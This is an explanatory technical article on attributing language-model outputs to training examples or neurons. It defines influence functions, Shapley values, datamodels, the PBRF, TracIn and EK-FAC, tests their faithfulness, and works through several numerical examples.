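# Training data attribution and neuron attribution in language models: definitions, comparison and tests of faithfulness

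## What does it mean to attribute an output to training examples or neurons?

Attributing a language model's output means giving each of many possible contributors a number for its share in producing that output. The contributors are training examples in training data attribution, and neurons, the small computing units inside the model, in neuron attribution. If a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", training data attribution returns a ranked list of training texts, while neuron attribution returns a ranked list of neurons.

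Training data attribution grew out of influence functions, a tool of robust statistics from the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017 (Deng, Hu and colleagues, *A Survey of Data Attribution*, 2025). Work on neurons in language models took much of its vocabulary from Dai and colleagues, who coined the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022. The two lines of research developed in separate communities that used different terms for similar ideas, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025). Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein found no earlier work that had contrasted them (*Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, 2024).

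### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

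During training, the correct next token is known, and the loss on it is −ln p(correct token). The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training computes this gradient on a batch of text, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

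Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters using a very large general corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed. A training document is absent when the model answers, so any effect it has on the answer comes through the parameters.

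### Where a neuron sits

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, also called layers. Each token position carries a vector known as the residual stream. A block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the stream. For block i, with attention output a and MLP output m, the stream r is a running sum:

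rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

After the last block, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

Inside the MLP, the model projects the incoming vector up to a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, after the nonlinearity and before the projection back down. Its activation is a number that varies with the input and the position. The neuron multiplies its own fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used repeatedly in this research, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

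The number of units needed to carry a behavior can depend on where in the MLP they are taken from. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that could carry subject–verb agreement in that model. Sets of neurons in the hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, one step later. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity gives each hidden coordinate its own role by acting on each one separately, while nothing in the architecture singles out the output coordinates.

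### One notation for both problems

Let the query q be a prompt together with the output to explain. Let the target quantity f(q) be a single number that represents the behaviour, such as the loss on "Warsaw". Let u₁ to uₙ be the units, either training examples or neurons. An attribution method gives each unit uᵢ a score sᵢ(q). The scores for one query form a vector with one entry per unit, and sorting them produces a ranking. Zhang and colleagues use essentially this scheme for both kinds of unit. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also works from such vectors, measuring how far two methods agree on each query and averaging over queries.

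By the usual convention, as Deng and colleagues describe it, a positive score means that a unit reinforces the behaviour, a negative score means that it opposes the behaviour, and a larger absolute value means a stronger influence. Some papers depart from this convention. When the target is the loss, a helpful training example lowers it, so the sign of the score depends on whether the formula includes a minus. Other methods drop the sign. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by absolute value, so a neuron that suppresses the answer can rank next to one that promotes it. A ranking also discards the size of the scores, so some unit comes first even if every score is negligible.

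### What each method returns for one query

The passages that training data attribution ranks highest for a factual prompt do not always state the fact. Chang and colleagues ran one such method on their 8-billion-parameter model. When the model correctly answered "Germany" to a prompt asking where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the top passage described a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages may contribute to general associations, such as the one between a first name and a nationality. By the same logic, the list for "The capital of Poland is" could include pages that state the fact, travel pages about Warsaw, texts about other Polish towns, and sentences of the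 same form about France or Hungary.

Neuron attribution returns entries like "layer 23, neuron 8079", which comes from an experiment by Arora and colleagues. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and 257 neurons scored above their threshold. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Neuron 8079 of layer 23 is in the "say a capital" group, and its automatically generated description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By rescaling this one activation, they switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. For the Polish query, we might hope to find neurons tied to Poland, to capitals and to the word "Warsaw". Readers can't tell what a neuron represents from its index, so someone has to supply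 a description, whereas anyone can read a retrieved document.

### The two counterfactuals

Behind a training example's score stands a question about a different training run. Write θ for the parameters after training on everything and θ′ for the parameters after training on everything except example z. The leave-one-out effect of z is

f(q; θ′) − f(q; θ)

Influence functions estimate this difference without the second training run.

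For a neuron the parameters stay as they are. The experimenter runs the same prompt again but overwrites the neuron's activation h with another value h*, and records

f(q; h replaced by h*) − f(q)

The new value may be zero, an average, or the neuron's activation on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of the other prompt affects which parts of the model the test finds. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while using those from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that register the language. In the Polish case, activations from "The capital of Germany is" would test which neurons represent the country, and activations from "The currency of Poland is" would test which represent the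 relation.

Testing a neuron's effect takes far less compute than testing a training example's. A researcher can change a neuron and run the model once more on a short prompt. Leaving out a training example requires another training run, and Chang and colleagues note that pretraining a large model is expensive to do even once. Researchers can therefore check many neuron scores directly by changing the neurons and measuring the effect, but they usually have to rely on substitutes for retraining when they check influence scores for large models.

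Removing one unit at a time can also miss units that matter. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that together make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. With most other MLP neurons in the same six layers already switched off, the divergence was 0.06 when all six neurons were present and 4.56 when all six were gone. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. One of the six could produce most of the effect alone, but the others compensated when it was removed. Not every group has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

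Training data should have the same problem. If thousands of web pages give Warsaw as Poland's capital, training without one of them will hardly change the model's answer to a question about the capital, even though the model learned it from those pages together.

### The target quantity changes the answer

A toy example shows how much an attribution depends on the choice of f. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The capital of Poland is", with logits of 4 for "Warsaw", 2 for "Kraków" and 2 for "Berlin". Neuron A adds 2 to the logits of both Polish cities, and neuron B adds 1 to the logits of both capitals.

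| Target quantity | Intact model | Without neuron A | Without neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Warsaw" | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Loss on "Warsaw" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Logit difference, "Warsaw" minus "Kraków" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit difference, "Warsaw" minus "Berlin" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron A matters more when we measure the effect on probability or loss. Neuron B accounts for the whole effect on the logit difference between "Warsaw" and "Kraków", while neuron A accounts for the whole effect on the difference between "Warsaw" and "Berlin". All three results are correct, but they explain different things. The first helps explain why the model predicts "Warsaw" at all, the second why it predicts "Warsaw" rather than another Polish city, and the third why it predicts "Warsaw" rather than another capital.

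For a single query with a one-token answer, probability and loss always give the same ranking, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. The rankings can differ when results are averaged over queries. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.6, even though the second rise is more than forty times as large in probability.

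The choice of target can change which components are flagged in a real model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "John gave a book to", where an earlier clause has named John and Mary and the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, then restored one component at a time. They found both components when they used the logit difference as the target, but only one when they used probability. Once the corruption has lowered the probability, it has little room to fall further, so a harmful component can go unnoticed. They recommend the logit difference, though both targets flagged both components when they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead.

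Shilov and colleagues saw a milder effect when they scored neurons by activation times gradient and varied the target, the quantity whose gradient they took. The resulting groups of neurons passed the causal tests on 9.94 percent of prompts when the target was the log-probability of the model's top prediction, 8.88 percent when it was the log-probability of the actual next token, and 8.74 percent when it was the margin between the top two predictions. Ranking neurons by activation size alone, which uses no target, gave 2.72 percent. In that setting, having a sensible target mattered much more than which one it was.

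The target for training data attribution can also be something other than a logit or a loss. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) allow any differentiable function of the parameters. They argue that using the loss on a single answer favours training texts that share its wording, so they replaced it with the strength of a direction in the model's internal activations, such as one associated with malicious answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on four datasets in which half the examples were faulty or harmful, then removed the top-ranked examples and trained again. The new target worked best on all four datasets at changing how malicious the retrained model was. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 with the loss.

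### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the top document for the Polish query reads "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". It would look like the right explanation even if the model had learned the fact from other documents. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

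Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people work with a model without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with its decisions.

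Two studies give evidence of the same gap in attribution. Chang and colleagues trained their finished model for one extra step on a single sentence and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Sentences already known to state the fact raised it by 0.52 percentage points on average. Sentences chosen by their influence method raised it by 0.90 points, though many of them did not state the fact. Arora and colleagues rescaled each of their six groups of neurons for the Dallas question. Five of the groups changed the model's top answer. The group labelled "state" did not, although its label fits the reasoning at least as well as the others. Those neurons may still affect the output without changing the top answer, but nobody could have predicted this difference from the label alone.

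So a method needs tests that intervene on the training data or the model. Two common tests are sufficiency, which checks whether the top-ranked units alone preserve the behaviour, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing them destroys it. No test observes the model's decision process directly. Each is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. For example, tests that delete the highest-scoring units often assume that units contribute independently, but the six neurons behind "an" do not. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail on some input, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task than classify it as faithful or unfaithful.

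## What should a training example's influence score measure?

Researchers broadly agree that an influence score should measure how much a training example contributed to the target quantity, but they define contribution in different ways. Each definition compares the actual training run with a different set of hypothetical runs, so the same document can have a large influence under one definition and none under another.

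### Removing one document or a group

The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is f(q; D without z) − f(q; D), where f(q; D) is the target quantity on query q after training on the data D. This assumes for now that training twice on the same data gives the same model. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the leave-one-out effect as the oldest influence measure and traces it to Cook and Weisberg's "case deletion diagnostics" of 1982. Measuring it for all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs.

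The effect of removing a group G has the same form:

f(q; D without G) − f(q; D)

The effect of removing a group of training examples need not equal the sum of the members' separate effects. Let f be 1 if the model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and 0 if it does not. Suppose two identical documents state this fact, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both takes f from 1 to 0. The group effect captures this dependence, but it is a single score for the pair and doesn't determine how to divide the credit between the documents. Measuring it also requires knowing which group to test, and n examples form 2ⁿ possible groups.

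### Averaging over many training sets

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a reward among players, divides the credit. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Put the examples in a random order, train on the first one, then on the first two, and so on, and record how much f changes when z joins. The Shapley value of z is the average change over all orders:

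φ(z) = (1/n) × sum over S of [f(q; S with z) − f(q; S)] / (number of subsets the size of S)

Here S runs over every subset of the data that leaves out z. Ghorbani and Zou show that only this formula, up to a constant factor, meets three conditions. An example that never makes a difference scores zero, two examples that always make the same difference score the same, and an example's score for the sum of two targets is the sum of its scores for each. With the factor 1/n, the scores add up to the difference in the target between training on all the data and training on none. Each of the two Warsaw documents scores 0.5.

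Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled some examples in each of three small datasets, then inspected examples from the lowest value upwards. Ranking by Shapley value found the errors with the fewest inspections on all three. Ranking by leave-one-out effect did reasonably well for one model, a logistic regression, but about as badly as random inspection for the other two. The number of training runs needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values from random orderings of the examples.

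It can also be wrong to give identical documents equal credit. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who copies another person's data takes part of its value without adding information. If the training set contains the original Warsaw document and nine copies of it, the original's author gets only a tenth of the credit.

A datamodel starts from prediction instead of fairness. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets of the data, each containing a fraction α of the examples. For one query they then fitted a linear function that predicts the output from the list of examples present:

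g(S) = w₀ + sum of w(z) over all z in S

The weights minimise the squared error between g(S) and f(q; S), with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The influence score of z is its weight w(z). On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, g's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on new subsets. Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 training runs at α = 50 percent for this result, and ran another 1.5 million at 10 percent.

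The fraction α determines how large a redundant group the weights can detect. Suppose that k identical documents state the Warsaw fact and that each is included in a subset independently with probability α. A copy then matters only when all the others are absent, so without the penalty its weight is (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹. In the table, credit is positive when removing an example lowers f.

| Measure | One copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
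|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing all copies together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each copy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Datamodel weight, each copy, α = 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Datamodel weight, each copy, α = 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

Ilyas and colleagues saw this with real images. For one test image, the datamodel fitted at 10 percent identified a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted at 50 percent missed. They expect the 50 percent datamodel to do better on an unusual image whose classification depends on just a few others, because small subsets nearly always lack those few and the fit spreads the credit across too many images.

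Besides the computation they require, both averages have the drawback of describing models trained on much less data than the one we want to explain. The Shapley value gives training sets of every size equal weight, so half of its weight falls on models trained on less than about half the data. Many of those language models would barely produce sentences.

### Deriving the influence function

To avoid retraining, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replace the all-or-nothing choice of keeping or removing z with a weight that can vary continuously. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Give z an extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

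R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At ε = 0 this is the original problem. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which removes z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Write Δ for the shift θ(ε) − θ̂. When ε is small, Δ is small too, and we can approximate each gradient by its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change times Δ:

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ ≈ 0

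H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The last term multiplies two small quantities, so we drop it. Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Setting ε = −1/n turns this into the effect of removal, (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying by the gradient of the target quantity gives the influence function's estimate:

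f(q; D without z) − f(q; D) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient of the loss on z gives the direction in which the parameters move when z is removed from training. The inverse Hessian increases this movement along flat directions, where the other training points offer little "resistance", in Koh and Liang's term. Multiplying by the gradient of f converts the movement into a change in the output. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it gets almost no influence.

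Koh and Liang's score is the derivative with respect to ε, which measures the effect of adding weight to z and so has a minus sign. Deng and colleagues use the removal form above. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also uses it and notes that the sign is reversed from Koh and Liang's. In the removal form, a helpful example gets a positive score if f is the loss on the query and a negative score if f is a logit difference or a log-probability.

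### A worked example

A model has one parameter θ and loss ½(θ − z)² on an example z. Its three training examples are 1, 2 and 6. The average loss is lowest at their mean, so θ̂ = 3. The Hessian is 1. The query is a test point z = 2, and the trained model's loss on it is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5.

The gradient on the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by (1/3) × (−3) = −1. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5, a change of −1.5. On the test point, the gradient is 1, so the predicted change in loss is −1. The loss actually changes from 0.5 to ½(1.5 − 2)² = 0.125, a change of −0.375. The predicted change is impossible because it would make the loss negative.

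| Example removed | Change in θ, predicted | Change in θ, retrained | Change in test loss, predicted | Change in test loss, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.67 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.625 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.375 |

The error in θ comes from the term we dropped. Removing one example of three also removes a third of the curvature, leaving 2/3, so the true change is −1 divided by 2/3, or −1.5. With n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so this error is tiny for a large dataset.

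The predicted change in loss is also wrong because the formula follows the tangent to the test loss at θ = 3, which has a slope of 1, while the curve flattens out and reaches zero at θ = 2. Moving θ by −1 lowers the loss by 0.5, half of what the tangent predicts. Retraining moves θ past this minimum to 1.5, which raises the loss again by 0.125. Correcting only the error in θ would make the prediction worse, because the tangent would then give a change of −1.5.

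The formula puts the three examples in the right order when we sort by signed score, but when we sort by absolute value, its order from most to least influential is 6, 1, 2, while retraining gives 1, 2, 6.

Both errors are larger when we remove a group of examples. Adding the scores of 1 and 2 predicts that removing both will raise the test loss by 1, but retraining on the remaining number, 6, gives θ = 6 and raises the loss by 7.5. For this reason, *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) keeps the next term of the approximation, which improved the correlation with the true group effects on linear models.

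### Where language models break the assumptions

The derivation needs a loss that can be differentiated twice, parameters that minimize it, and a Hessian that can be inverted. Koh and Liang guarantee the third condition by assuming that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A language model doesn't meet the second or third condition. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) isn't zero and the first term of the expansion doesn't vanish. A network with billions of parameters also has many directions in which the training loss is flat or curves downwards.

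When the loss has flat directions, the change in the parameters is not uniquely defined. Suppose we replace θ in the example with the sum of two parameters, *a* + *b*. Any pair that adds up to 3 now minimises the loss, and after removing 6, any pair that adds up to 1.5 does. The data don't determine how far *a* alone should move. The Hessian here is singular (it has no inverse), and as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes, there is then no unique response to a change in the data.

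The usual fix, called damping, adds a small positive number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. Practitioners often also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature for standard losses. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead avoids the inverse by replacing the single set of trained parameters with an average over a distribution of parameters.

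Koh and Liang had some evidence that damping is enough. They used it on an image network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged, and the predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. But they measured the actual changes by continuing to train from the parameters they already had, not by retraining from scratch.

### The proximal Bregman response function

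Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that this difference matters. In their view, damped influence functions are poor estimates of retraining because they estimate something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

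(1/n) × sum of Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

with ε = 1/n for removing z. The last term penalises distance from the trained parameters. The middle term rewards doing worse on z. The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training examples, which it measures with the Bregman divergence. For outputs y and yₛ on example i, where Lᵢ is the loss as a function of the output, this is

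Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

It is the height of the loss curve at y above the tangent drawn at yₛ. For squared error, it equals ½(y − yₛ)². For a language model's loss, it is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which does not depend on the correct token.

That substitution solves the convergence problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sketches why. The first and last terms are never negative and both are zero at θₛ, so θₛ is an exact minimum when ε = 0, wherever training stopped. We can then repeat the derivation of the influence function with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as the exact influence on a different object. This is true for an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, but removing a whole example still involves a linear approximation.

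In the three-number example with λ = 1, removing the number 6 changes θ by −1.5 under retraining, −0.6 under the PBRF and −0.5 under the damped formula. The formula is therefore a close approximation to the PBRF but a poor one to retraining.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in five image networks trained on handwritten digits. They deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the measured ones. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. Most of the gap to retraining arose because the estimates and retraining measure different effects. Retraining starts from scratch, has no penalty for moving away from the trained model, and continues to improve an unfinished model on all its other data. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the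 matrix inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The same differences explained most of the gap in their one language model, a two-layer transformer, where unfinished training contributed the most.

This reply justifies the formula, but not the claim people usually want to make with it. The PBRF describes what happens if we push this particular model to do worse on one document while holding its other predictions in place. Bae and colleagues show this is enough to find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't tell us whether a model trained without the document would have learned the fact anyway.

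### Randomness in training

Two training runs on identical data give different outputs because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. So far we have ignored this variation. The leave-one-out effect measured from one pair of runs is the effect of the document plus the difference caused by this randomness.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers repeatedly with and without each example and tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. On 500 images from CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied, both far above the usual threshold of 0.05. On 150 handwritten digits, the values were 0.33 and 0.03. Some pairs of training and test images did show a consistent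 effect, but they were rare, and the paper recommends trusting attribution only for those pairs. The effect of one document among hundreds of millions should be much harder to detect than that of one image among 500.

If the output varies between training runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of m runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/m). For an effect of σ/100 to be twice its standard error, we need 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it.

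Researchers can cancel part of the noise by pairing the runs with and without a passage, so that both use the same starting parameters and data order. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 1,024 Wikipedia passages. Measuring the effects of 50 passages with 50 random seeds still took 2,550 training runs.

Removing larger groups of examples strengthens the signal, but noise remains. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) trained models on random subsets and compared the variance due to randomness in training with the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio of the first to the second was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Under the paper's formula, training only one model per subset divides the correlation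 between predicted and measured outputs by √(1 + r), where r is this ratio. Even a method that predicted each subset's average output perfectly would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.48 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.85 for GPT-2.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes the randomness of training part of the definition. Training on D produces a distribution of values of f(q) across possible runs, and the distributional influence of z is the difference between that distribution and the one without z. One measure of this difference is the difference in means, which is the leave-one-out effect averaged over runs. Others are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

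These measures can rank examples differently. Suppose every run trained with a certain document gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6, but when the document is removed, half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.3. The mean is still 0.6, so every measure based on averages misses the document's effect, which is to keep the probability stable across runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem, where removing one point barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the spread of predictions.

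They also dispute the usual interpretation of failed leave-one-out tests. They argue that a method can predict the distribution well and still correlate poorly with retraining, because the signal is weak and the measurements are noisy. This could partly explain the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they deleted single examples.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify the influence function without assuming a convex loss. They consider how the final parameters depend on the weight of z, as measured by differentiating through every step of training. They prove that if the step sizes shrink suitably and the run settles into a local minimum, this derivative approaches the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions. On a small regression task, predictions from the two correlated at about 0.9 late in training. Adding the predicted shift to a trained model's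 parameters then gives an approximate sample of a model trained without z. The proof requires training to run long enough to settle, and language models generally aren't trained that long.

Averaging over runs also changes what the score explains. Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels describe the class of models that a training procedure produces, not any specific model. The same is true of a mean over random seeds. If a deployed model gives a strange answer that most reruns wouldn't give, those scores can fail to identify its cause. The PBRF is defined for a specific trained model, but it describes a small adjustment of that model rather than its training history.

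## How are influence scores computed for language models?

For a document z, the influence function estimates the effect of removal as (1/n) g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and g(q) is the gradient of the target quantity, for now the loss on the query. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so a ranking needs only

s(z) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

With this sign, helpful documents get positive scores.

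The Hessian H has one row and one column for each of the model's p parameters. According to the survey by Deng and colleagues, the exact calculation takes about np² + p³ operations and requires storing p² numbers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up about 256 exabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take about 16 million years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

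Even if H⁻¹ took no compute to calculate, we would still need the gradient g(z) for every document. Computing these gradients takes a forward and a backward run over every candidate document, which we call a gradient pass. Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on its corpus twice, so one gradient pass over that corpus takes roughly half as much compute as pretraining did. Storing all 365 million gradients at full size would take about 12 exabytes. A practical estimator therefore needs a substitute for H⁻¹ that takes little compute and a way to avoid storing full gradients.

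Koh and Liang avoided forming H by using an iterative method called LiSSA. It starts from r₀ = g(q) and repeats

rⱼ = g(q) + (I − Hⱼ) rⱼ₋₁

where Hⱼ is the Hessian on a randomly drawn example, scaled so that the sequence settles. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and a query gradient of 1, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. Each step costs about as much as a gradient and needs only p numbers in memory. But Koh and Liang needed about n steps for accurate results, and every new query starts the sequence again.

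### Gradient dot products and TracIn

The simplest substitute for H is the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product:

s(z) = g(q) · g(z)

One step of plain gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −η g(z) and so changes the query loss by about −η g(q) · g(z). The dot product g(q) · g(z) is therefore approximately proportional to the drop in query loss from that step. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity. Both scores take one gradient pass, and if we have all the queries in advance, we can discard each document's gradient as soon as we have scored it.

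TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these drops over the training steps that actually used z:

TracIn(z) = sum over steps t that used z of ηₜ gₜ(q) · gₜ(z)

The subscript t means that the gradient is computed at the parameters the model had at step t. Developers rarely save the parameters at every step, so implementations use a few checkpoints. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eight and weighted each dot product by the learning rate times the number of steps the checkpoint represents. This requires storing eight copies of the model and computing the gradients once for each copy.

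Earlier checkpoints can be used to detect influence that is no longer measurable at the final one. If a model learned early on that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, documents stating this produce almost no gradient by the end of training. Chang and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their method's poor results on very common facts. TracIn has a different limitation, because it counts the immediate effect of each training step but ignores how later training changed that effect.

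### EK-FAC and the curvature of one layer

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps much more of the Hessian's information. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a language model's loss equals the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix is the average of g gᵀ over the training inputs, where g is the gradient for a next token drawn from the model's own predictions. EK-FAC then drops the interactions between layers, leaving one block per layer.

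Take a single linear layer that turns an input vector a into an output Wa. Let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the matrix b aᵀ. Written out as one long vector it is the Kronecker product a ⊗ b, which contains every entry of a multiplied by every entry of b. The layer's block is then

average of (a ⊗ b)(a ⊗ b)ᵀ = average of (aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ B

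where A is the average of aaᵀ and B is the average of bbᵀ. The last step assumes that the layer's inputs and its output gradients are statistically independent. In return, the inverse of A ⊗ B is simply A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹. If G is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the shape of W, multiplying by the inverse block gives B⁻¹ G A⁻¹.

One matrix in each MLP of Llama 3.1 8B maps 4,096 inputs to 14,336 outputs, so it has about 59 million weights. Its full block would have 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and B together have 222 million.

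A layer with one weight shows the error that the independence assumption can cause. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2 on half the tokens, and a is 2 and b is 1 on the other half. The true curvature, the average of a²b², is then 4. If a and b are instead both 1 on half the tokens and both 2 on the rest, the true curvature is 8.5. The factorisation multiplies the average of a² by the average of b², which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 in both cases.

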